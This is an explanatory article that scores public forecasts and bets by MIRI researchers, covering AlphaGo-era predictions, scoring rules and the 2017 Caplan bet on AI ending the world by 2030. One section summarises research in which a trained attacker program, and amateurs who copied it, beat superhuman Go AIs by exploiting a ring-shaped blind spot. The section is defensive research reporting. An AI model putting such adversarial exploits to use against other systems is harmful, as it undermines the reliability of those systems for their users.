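# Scorable predictions and bets made by MIRI researchers since 2016

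## What makes a forecast scorable, and whose forecasts are counted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from artificial intelligence smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring about such AI sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that getting such AI to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, later called AI alignment. It took its present name in 2013. In 2020 its leaders grew pessimistic that research would succeed in time, and since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into public argument. It holds that all AI development should stop until someone solves alignment.

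Yudkowsky is the best-known forecaster of the group. His essays on human reasoning led to the community blog LessWrong, where much of the argument about his forecasts has taken place. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (2015) that he had just become MIRI's executive director. He is now its president and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, whom MIRI's *Team* page lists under communications, has answered Yudkowsky's critics online.

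MIRI researchers' forecasting record matters because nobody can check their central forecast, that smarter-than-human AI will probably kill everyone, until it is too late to use the answer. *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported an interview in which Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%. Readers who cannot settle the underlying arguments may reasonably ask how earlier forecasts from the same people turned out. Yudkowsky has pointed to his own record, writing that he "came off better" than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI would advance. Critics reply that he is boasting of a track record he does not have.

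### Which statements count

A statement counts if someone working at MIRI at the time made it publicly in 2016 or later, and it is specific enough for others to check.

The 2016 cut-off excludes some good material, including a bet from 2008 that is still open. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a reader calling himself Unknown sent Yudkowsky $10 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky must pay if someone builds a superintelligent AI without attending to its friendliness and the world survives. A remark from March 2005 is also too early, and it was recorded too late to score. A guest at a party recalled Yudkowsky saying that an AI victory over Go champions would be a sign of real progress, but the guest first wrote this down in 2022, long after such a victory. The cut-off also favors Yudkowsky by excluding early predictions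 that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher outside MIRI who has debated him at length, called "insane".

Some critics, such as Jotto999 (2022) in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, want a stricter rule, under which forecasts must be on record beforehand, unambiguous, numerical, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. Very little from MIRI would meet all four conditions. Bensinger, however, endorsed Elizabeth van Nostrand's points that narrow, precise forecasts are much harder to fake than other kinds but suit only a small subset of problems, and often not the most important ones. The rule here therefore admits remarks without a number. Such remarks can turn out right or wrong, but nobody can compute how much credit they earn.

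### Four kinds of statement

Bets with stakes are the most clearly scorable forecasts, because they have terms and an opponent with a motive to enforce them. But they don't show exactly how likely the bettor thinks the outcome is. Someone who risks $1 to win $20 expects a profit if they put the chance of winning above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so the same bet would suit someone who believes 6% and someone who believes 60%.

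A stated probability removes that uncertainty. The best-known item in the record is a bet in which Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly school contest, by 2025. Soares's figure for extinction, "above 50%", is less precise than it looks because it covers everything from just over 50% to certainty. It can also count only against him as a public forecast, because nobody would be left to credit him if it came true.

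Dated or conditional remarks are more common. Yudkowsky wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050" for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. That implies better than even odds of AGI by 2050, but the remark gives no exact probability or year. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI similarly wrote that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. MIRI also made a conditional forecast there that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. If the decade ends without such AI, that forecast is void and counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

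The remaining kind is the antiprediction, a claim that sounds as if it needs special knowledge but follows from ignorance. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, a man puts his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because "either I win or I don't". We can tell him that he will not win because no one knows which of several million combinations will come up, and his ticket is only one of them. In disputes about AI, the more important form is a remark that some event would not be surprising. *The Problem* has one of these too, saying that MIRI "would be uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. MIRI will have given warning if such AI arrives in that time, but it will not have been wrong if none does, because it never said that it would.

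### How scoring works

Suppose Anna gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben gives 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better. If it rains, Anna scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and Ben scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it stays dry, Anna scores 0.3² = 0.09 and Ben scores 0.6² = 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

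The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0, which is the best possible score, and all other scores are negative.

| Forecaster | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Logarithmic, rain | Logarithmic, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.74 bits | −0.51 bits |
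| Ben (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.74 bits | −1.32 bits |

If it rains, Ben is ahead by one bit, because he gave rain twice the probability Anna did (60 / 30 = 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1). If it stays dry, Anna is ahead by 0.81 bits, because she gave a dry day 70% and he gave it 40%, a ratio of 1.75. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should give Ben twice Anna's weight after rain. Bits from independent questions add up, so ten such results in a row would favour Ben by 1,024 to 1.

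Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If Anna believes 30% and says 30%, she expects a Brier score of 0.21; if she says 60% to sound bolder, she expects 0.30. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but loses 6.6 bits under the logarithmic score, and one who says 100% loses infinitely many. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a wrong forecast of 100% to a gambler staking everything on the wrong outcome and having nothing left to play with.

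The same arithmetic explains why an antiprediction can hardly lose. Suppose "I wouldn't rule it out" means 5%, and a rival gives the event 1%. If the event happens, the speaker gains 2.3 bits on the rival. If it doesn't, the speaker loses 0.06 bits. This is fair if every forecast is scored, because 39 small losses cancel one large gain. But people remember the success and don't count the 39 events that didn't happen. If the speaker wrote down no number, people can also later remember the 5% as a much higher probability.

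Scoring also distinguishes being accurate from being more accurate than somebody else, which arguments about MIRI often confuse. If Carla gives rain a 15% chance and it rains, Anna beats her by a full bit, but Anna's 0.49 is far worse than the 0.25 of a person who says 50% every day. People forecasting AI have had many chances to beat others with an inaccurate forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it, so a forecaster could have expected too little progress and still outscored all of these groups.

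Comparing two forecasters is still easier than measuring how accurate one is alone. Nobody learns the "true" chance of a one-off event, but *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that differences in score reveal, in the long run, which of two people estimates such chances better. The comparison works only if both answer the same questions. In a town where it rains one day in ten, anyone can average 0.09 by saying 10% every morning, but that doesn't make them a better forecaster than someone who averages 0.20 in a town with changeable weather. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events.

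### Small samples, chosen questions and hindsight

Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the events to which a person gives 80%, about 80% happen. A handful of results is too few to show whether someone is calibrated. If a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of five independent events, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer will happen and the forecaster will look overconfident. If the real chance of each event is only 50%, four or five will still happen about 19% of the time, making a poor forecaster who said 80% look excellent.

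It takes more questions than most people would expect to tell which of two forecasters is better. MacKay compares an ideal forecaster, who knows the true probabilities, with one who is always ten percentage points off, on events that are close to coin flips. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay once won a World Cup prediction tournament at the University of York by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributes the win to luck. The number of questions needed falls with the square of the gap, so about 16 questions would distinguish a forecaster who is fifty points off as reliably as 400 distinguish one who is ten points off. MIRI and its critics differ by that much on extinction, but that question has not been resolved. They differed by eight points on the olympiad, and Christiano expected the result to be "mostly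 noise".

Short contests may even favour exaggeration or luck over skill and honesty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated a tournament of ten questions, in which skilled forecasters who gave their honest probabilities did worse than forecasters who pushed theirs towards 0 or 100%, and worse than lucky forecasters with no skill. According to Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), winning is better evidence of ability when even the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. This is probably the case for recent questions about AI. However, Aldous's model assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, whereas the forecasters Todd examined mostly erred in the same direction.

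A forecaster's score also depends on which questions they choose. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open, treats raw Brier scores as misleading because users can pick easy questions. It instead compares each score with other people's scores on the same question, but remarks on social media usually have no such scores for comparison. Yudkowsky has also declined to give dates, which leaves fewer claims that could prove him wrong. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his spoken probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions.

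People who compile a forecaster's record also choose which forecasts to include. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected examples of Yudkowsky's forecasts after reading old papers and mailing lists that lowered his opinion of Yudkowsky's record. He acknowledged that this could affect how representative the examples are. Peter McCluskey, in Yudkowsky's defense, cited Yudkowsky's purchase of shares on 23 March 2020, the day of that year's market low. McCluskey knew of no other attempt by Yudkowsky to time the market, but an ill-timed purchase would have been much less likely to be mentioned.

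A loosely worded forecast is hard to score because people can reinterpret it once they know the outcome. In April 2022 the forecast date for an early form of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter whether the site's users would forecast more sensibly if they had to predict what their own estimate would be in three years. A month later the date moved again by a similar amount, and he claimed "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, objected that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and that more probably everyone would have forgotten the tweet. A commenter called artifex accepted for the sake of argument that the tweet was a prediction and asked how much credit it deserved. Metaculus's median date for general AI was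 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038. Because the median moved so much, most users of the site would have expected it to become five years earlier at some point within three years, so predicting such a change deserves almost no credit.

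## AlphaGo in 2016: a warning sign, a losing bet and remarks during the match

Yudkowsky's earliest forecasts after the 2016 cut-off concern Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Go has far more possible moves at each turn, and programs that relied on search alone stayed well below professional level.

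DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, got past this with its program AlphaGo, which also searched but used two neural networks to guide the search. A "policy network" picked out the moves worth considering. A "value network" estimated each side's chance of winning from a position, so the program did not have to play every line out to the end. According to Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*, AlphaGo learned from human experts and by playing millions of games against itself.

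In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind held the news back until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program. Fan was a 2-dan professional. Lee Sedol of South Korea held the top rank, 9 dan, and was one of the best players in the world. According to Wikipedia, he and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March, and AlphaGo won all but the fourth.

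### The January warning

On the day the Fan Hui result was announced, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that it was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI. He said the 1997 chess match and self-driving cars had not been such signs. Human masters play Go largely by intuition. If a neural network could learn to do the same, he reasoned, then human intelligence might not be very complicated, and existing methods might already capture important parts of it. He did not mean that deep learning in particular would be the final step.

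He added that he had already named a result like this as a warning sign, but only in private conversation, so he gets no credit for it here. The main claim can't be scored either, because he gave no date and a sign that time *might* be short is compatible with almost anything that happened later.

In support, Yudkowsky made a claim that is easier to check, that AlphaGo had arrived at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. The claim matched earlier expectations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2014 that programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Christiano later disputed how far AlphaGo had departed from the trend, in talks with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast when advanced AI will arrive. The talks took place in September 2021, and the three published a transcript. Christiano estimated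 that programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years before, but one of those stones came from running it on more hardware, so the gain was close to the old trend.

Christiano found a much larger jump when he included the stronger version that DeepMind published in 2017. It was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a single game. Programs had previously gained some 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he estimated that it was "probably 10 years ahead". Yudkowsky distrusted the measurement in stones and suspected that someone had picked it afterwards to make the past look smooth. Christiano replied that the trend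 graph he had used dated from 2014. A decade is about right for the 2017 version, but on Christiano's figures it was too much for the version Yudkowsky was writing about.

### The forecast about machine programming

The same post contains a more useful forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that the next sign might be "a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability". He did not expect the jump to reach human level, but it would let AI do things that people had considered impossibly difficult for it.

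Two systems fit that description fairly well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model further trained on public code. They gave it 164 short programming problems described in English and tested its answers. Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general language model it descended from, solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Yujia Li and colleagues at DeepMind entered their system in simulated versions of ten recent programming contests. On average it ranked within the top 54.3% of entrants, close to the middle of a field of competitive programmers.

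It is less clear that the jump was discontinuous. GPT-3 solved none of the problems and the full Codex model solved 28.8%, but OpenAI also trained smaller versions of Codex, and their scores rose steadily with size. A version with 300 million parameters, a fortieth the size of the full model, solved about 13%. People who saw only the headline systems would have missed this gradual rise.

Yudkowsky did not say in 2021 that his warning sign had arrived. He told Cotra that Codex could matter far more to the economy than Google's use of machine learning to share work among its chips, but he also thought it a poor comparison with chess programs, because "Codex is playing part of the game". He predicted that once Codex was replacing most programmers on $50,000 a year, the wait until it replaced most of those who earn as much as a top Go player would be "pretty darned short". Cotra found a website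 that put Lee's income at $350,000, and Yudkowsky told her not to believe such sites. To score the forecast, someone would have to set the higher salary, define what counts as replacing most programmers, and decide how many months count as short.

### The bet against AlphaGo

Although Yudkowsky took the January result as a warning, he did not expect AlphaGo to beat Lee in March. He recalled in the 2021 talks that superforecasters had given it a 20% chance and that he "didn't disagree with that at the time". He has since said that he bet his own money on Lee and advised others to do the same. In the last days before the match he grew nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on Lee. By his own account, he did so because he had begun to feel incompetent on the subject and to doubt that the superforecasters knew more than he did, not because he had come to expect an AlphaGo win.

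He has not published the size of the bets, the odds or the other party, and the 20% comes from memory five years later. He recorded the loss sooner, writing in October 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". People do not usually invent losing bets, so his account is better evidence than an equally vague memory of a win would be.

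Most people who knew Go agreed with him. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported after the Fan match that experts thought Lee might still win. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude (2016) polled members of a Go forum. Of 113 voters, 80 expected Lee to win, 23 expected AlphaGo to and 10 thought it too close to call.

Ratings also suggested that the October version of AlphaGo was weaker than Lee. One forum member cited a site that gave Fan a 3% chance of beating Lee in a single game, which puts Fan about 600 Elo points below Lee. Another member read from DeepMind's chart that AlphaGo was about 250 points above Fan. The October program was therefore some 350 points below Lee, and would have won about 12% of single games against him and about 1% of five-game matches. It needed to gain about 230 points by March to have a 20% chance of winning the match,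 and about 410 to have a 65% chance. At Christiano's figure of 200 points a year, earlier Go programs would have gained about 80 points in those five months, so even a 20% chance assumed progress at nearly three times the old pace.

DeepMind's behavior was a better clue. A user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open argued in February that a team with only a 5% chance of winning would hardly have put up a $1 million prize, or scheduled the match for March when it could have waited until April or May. DeepMind, unlike outsiders, knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Anyone could have made this argument from the public announcement, and it justified putting AlphaGo's chance of winning well above 20%.

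### The dispute over the 20%

After the 2021 transcript appeared, a commenter on LessWrong looked up the old forecasts. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and the crowd on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. The commenter proposed marking Yudkowsky's statement as false. Yudkowsky had used the episode as evidence against superforecasters, saying that they "did already suck once in my observation". If they had been right about AlphaGo while he was wrong, the episode would instead be a reason to trust them more and him less.

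Yudkowsky answered that anyone could forecast on either site. He remembered superforecasters in particular being around 20%, and said he would be surprised to have misremembered so badly because he had bet money on it. He linked to one example, which he thought he might have read at the time.

In the linked discussion on Good Judgment Open, one superforecaster was indeed far below the crowd, first giving AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning the match and then lowering it to 5%. This person ranked the forecast among their five most confident out of about fifty, and put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65–75%. Their reasons were that Fan was a much weaker player than Lee, that AlphaGo still had weaknesses typical of Go programs, and that chess programs had taken nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating the world champion. They also warned another user not to copy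 them, because their own recent scores had been "awful". In another thread on the site, a second superforecaster gave 8% after thinking for 45 to 75 minutes, and admitted that part of the 8% was "playing the game", since the site ranks its users.

So two superforecasters were even more confident in Lee than Yudkowsky was, but this does not show that superforecasters as a group were near 20%. The same user started both exchanges, because those two forecasts were so far from the 60% or more that others were giving. On Metaculus, a fair number of people had chosen 20%, but more than four in five had chosen something higher. His defence could be correct, but only an average of the superforecasters' forecasts alone could confirm it.

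Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) lists a final crowd forecast of 98%, from 571 forecasters. The question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games, so the forecast should be left out of the comparison.

| Forecast before the match | Chance for AlphaGo | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident superforecaster | 5% | 0.90 | −4.32 bits |
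| Other superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 | −3.64 bits |
| Yudkowsky, as he recalled it | 20% | 0.64 | −2.32 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 bits |
| Metaculus crowd | 64% | 0.13 | −0.64 bits |
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 65% | 0.12 | −0.62 bits |

Yudkowsky scores 1.7 bits worse than the crowd on Good Judgment Open, which gave the actual outcome 3.25 times the probability he did. The gap is the same whichever side is right about the superforecasters' forecast. If they were at 20%, he shared their error by deferring to them, and if they were not, he deferred to a consensus that didn't exist.

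One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued instead that forecasters had been surprised earlier, by AlphaGo's win over Fan. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recalls that Metaculus's probability of a program beating a professional rose from 30% to 90% on that news. But the question covered only 2016, so a person could have answered 30% while fully expecting the breakthrough in 2017 or 2018. Yudkowsky's own account fits the defender's argument better than his remark about superforecasters does. In 2021 he said that most of his surprise came from learning that AlphaGo had beaten Fan, and relatively little from Lee's defeat. He also said that he could not have told anyone in 2015 that progress in Go would break above trend.

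People who were around MIRI in early 2016 remember the reaction to AlphaGo differently. One person who visited the office the week of the news recalls that the staff were not caught off guard and saw it as the kind of thing they had been warning about. Another acquaintance recalls that everyone near MIRI was surprised to see it in the 2010s, because they had expected it in the 2020s or 2030s. Both accounts can be true, since a person may expect sudden jumps and still be surprised by the date of this one.

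### The tweet during the first game

While the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky tweeted that the most surprising outcome of the match would be "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five". AlphaGo won 4–1, a margin of three games. If he meant the margin of victory, this was the result he had said would surprise him most.

In the tweet, Yudkowsky must have meant the number of games the winner took, not the margin of victory. The players had agreed to play all five games whatever the score, so the margin could only be one, three or five, and nobody could win by four. On that reading, 3–2 was the surprising result, and 4–1 was one of the two he expected. His explanation a few days later confirms this. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and that it was improbable that AlphaGo would have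 improved by exactly enough for "a nearly even fight". He thought AI passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability, and joked that AI had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

So the tweet was right, but he deserves very little credit for it. The table shows how likely each score is, whoever wins, under different assumptions about the players' strength. The last row shows how the 103 forum members who picked a score voted.

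| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched players | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| One player wins 90% of games | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Every level of strength equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Votes of Go players before the match | 34% | 46% | 20% |

A score of 4–1 is almost as likely between equals (31%) as between players of very different strength (33%), so it favors Yudkowsky's theory by less than a tenth of a bit of evidence. A 5–0 result would have favored it by more than three bits. Yudkowsky was not alone in thinking 3–2 the least likely result. The Go players also gave it the fewest votes, though most of them picked the wrong winner.

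### "Far outclassed", and then game 4

Yudkowsky wrote a longer essay after AlphaGo won the second game, and posted it while the third was going the same way. Professional commentators on the first two games had seen balanced positions that eventually tipped towards AlphaGo. Yudkowsky suspected that the positions had never been balanced and that Lee had been losing ground steadily through small errors that nobody noticed. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so its lead might not show up as territory that a human could count. It seemed likely, he wrote, that Lee was "far outclassed by a superhuman player", and for all anyone could tell AlphaGo might win even after giving him a one-stone start.

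He also remarked, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He compared people who think they can see AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. He granted that AlphaGo did not play perfectly, just as share prices are sometimes wrong, but argued that if a human prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, the human should conclude that they have misjudged the moves. He called this property "instrumental efficiency". It matters to his wider argument because he expects people to be in the same position with any AI much smarter than they are.

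Lee won the next game. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, until Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Fortune (2016) reported that AlphaGo made another major mistake early in the fifth game, two days later, and that some observers worried it would lose because of it. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also spoke of an "initial big mistake", though AlphaGo recovered and won. Within three days of the essay, people had spotted two mistakes in AlphaGo's play, and its makers had agreed about at least one.

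Yudkowsky soon added a public note at the head of the essay, saying that the loss had surprised him and had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He wrote that partly superhuman machine play, flawed enough for a human to understand and sometimes defeat, might last longer than he had thought. He also allowed that the seemingly even positions might come from a quirk of AlphaGo's search method and not prove hidden strength. Forecasters on Metaculus had also thought a win by Lee unlikely, giving him a 25% chance on *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, or about 9% for each game.

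He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than only slightly better than Lee. In his view, some of its moves looked stupid because humans could not follow them, and a few were in fact stupid. MIRI had not thought much about AI of this kind. One of Hanson's readers objected that there was no bug, and that AlphaGo was only somewhat better than Lee, who had played better that day.

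The five-game match is too short to show which view is right. A player who wins 95% of games has about a 23% chance of losing at least one game in five, and an equal player has about a 19% chance of winning four or more. Lee remained the only human to beat AlphaGo in its 74 official games, so the later games support Yudkowsky's view of its strength, at least for later versions of the program. A fair test of whether the losses come from particular defects would need many more games against a program of the same kind.

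Yudkowsky asked for a similar check, writing that "we'll know for sure in a few years", when several superhuman programs could review the games and show whether Lee's chances had been slipping from the start. Anyone can now do this with free programs much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. To support his claim, their analysis would have to show Lee's chances falling steadily during the stretches when the professionals thought the game was even.

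### AlphaGo Zero and the argument with Hanson

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, starting with only the rules. A mailing-list post from that month, *Progress in AI seems to be accelerating*, quotes press reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee, and that it ran on four specialised processors where the older version had used 48. It reached that level after three days of training.

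AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the 2016 AlphaGo shows that the earlier version was far from perfect play. It gives little support to the claim that Lee was outclassed, because it doesn't measure the gap between him and the version he played. The result mainly led Yudkowsky to revive his argument with Hanson. He wrote that month that Hanson, in their 2008 debate, had expected slow progress because an AI would need a great store of detailed knowledge, much of it built up by many companies trading parts with one another. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better for it. He added that no program had come close to beating a professional two years before, and that one laboratory had since built a program so strong that the contest was no longer interesting.

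In the same post, Yudkowsky admitted losing the money and argued that the loss supported his view. He said he lost his bet against AlphaGo's speed because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the line from Hanson's view to his own. That is a fair argument if Hanson would have given AlphaGo's progress an even lower probability. If Hanson had said 10% to Yudkowsky's 20%, Yudkowsky would have scored one bit better under logarithmic scoring. But Hanson gave no number, and the crowds on two websites, who had no theory of sudden AI progress, gave it more than 20%.

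Hanson replied that the dispute was over whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy, and that AlphaGo Zero was not evidence about that. He had always agreed that AI could make the economy grow faster. He noted that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow domains without coming close to such broad growth. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and those tools had not added up to a general intelligence. Yudkowsky had already granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo was clearly not general, but he thought it should not have appeared in a world where AI must advance slowly and piecemeal.

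Neither of them made a forecast in the exchange. In his post, Yudkowsky interprets a result he already knew, and the only bet he mentions is the one he lost.

### How amateurs came to beat superhuman programs

Better evidence on "superhuman with bugs" came in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had. They trained a second program solely to beat it, and let this attacker consult KataGo's network during training to see how KataGo would reply. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo could examine ten million positions before each move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any professional.

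The attacker won without being good at Go. It built a small group of stones, lured KataGo into surrounding them with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated ring-shaped groups as safe until it was too late to save them, although a competent human would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the games, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked, though less often, on other Go programs that the attacker had not trained against.

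The weakness was hard to repair. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games against the updated version. The researchers then trained a defender through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a new attacker won 81% of games against it. A different network design did not solve the problem either. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

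These results closely fit "superhuman with bugs". The programs are much stronger than any human in ordinary play, and they lose because of a specific, repeatable defect. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody has shown that it had this weakness. Yudkowsky also coined the phrase to explain a loss that had already happened, and he did not forecast that such defects would persist. If anything, his essay suggests the opposite, since he expected "debugged, unambiguously superhuman" programs to settle the matter in a few years. Eight years later, researchers still had not managed to debug the superhuman programs.

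The comparison with share prices holds up less well. By Yudkowsky's definition, anyone who can forecast a systematic departure from winning play has found an inefficiency in the program, and Pelrine could forecast one well enough to win nearly every game. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a computer discovered this flaw and people only copied the method afterwards. But Lee found move 78 without a computer's help.

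### Verdicts

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Fan Hui result is a sign that time might be short (January 2016) | Cannot be scored; no deadline |
| The next sign might be a jump in machine programming (January 2016) | Weak hit; "might" and no date, and the suddenness is debatable |
| AlphaGo has a 20% chance against Lee (before the match, recalled in 2021) | Miss, with money lost |
| A friend should buy out of a bet on Lee (last days before the match, recalled in 2021) | Good advice, but not a forecast |
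| A 3–2 result would be the most surprising (during game 1) | Hit on the only workable reading; almost no credit |
| Lee is far outclassed (after game 2) | Unsettled; he partly withdrew it after game 4 |
| People cannot spot AlphaGo's mistakes (after game 2) | Miss, within days |
| AlphaGo is probably "superhuman with bugs" (after game 4) | Well supported for later programs; an explanation more than a forecast |
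| Debugged superhuman programs will exist in a few years (after game 4) | Right about "superhuman", wrong about "debugged" |

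## The 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan on the end of the world by 2030

Losing money on AlphaGo led Yudkowsky to bet with Bryan Caplan on whether the world would end by 2030. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, often bets publicly on his opinions and had never lost. In March 2016 he published an exchange in which he asked people who fear one disaster and dismiss the rest to explain their choice (Caplan 2016). Yudkowsky answered by listing the steps of his argument about AI and asking which one Caplan denied. Ten months later Caplan still found the fear "fanciful", and the two agreed to the bet.

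### The terms

Caplan (2017) announced the bet in January and published its full terms, which Yudkowsky had written. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT.

Under the terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface and an AI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity could have used in space for things of little human value. Caplan wins if AI kills 90% of people, or if it takes over every government and lets people live. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but not if they build one that ends the world after they release it without keeping control of it.

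Under the bet's terms, the world counts as surviving if everything looks normal on the day, even if someone argues that an AI is deceiving everybody. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir owes the money if that heir inherited more than $200 from him.

A win for Caplan would not refute most of Yudkowsky's position. If Yudkowsky expected extinction by 2030, he would have been wrong about that, but the bet doesn't test whether smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone if it arrived later.

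### Why they made it

Doubling $100 in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, so Caplan called the bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure. He thought higher rates were very unlikely, but "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. He would have offered the same odds against the world ending from any cause.

Yudkowsky explained his side in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky's Trump bet was wrong, but it had nothing to do with AI. The comment also supports him a little in the dispute over the 20% figure for AlphaGo. Ten months after the match, when his memory was fresher than in 2021, he was already saying he had bet with the superforecasters, though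 the comment gives no figure for their forecast.

Yudkowsky wrote that he proposed the new bet "to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability". The joke was that if Caplan always wins, having him bet on the world's survival would ensure it. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive in the announcement. Yudkowsky warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but allowed that readers might learn something from the date. When he jokingly considered what favor he could get from Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask".

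### Why the pessimist gets the money first

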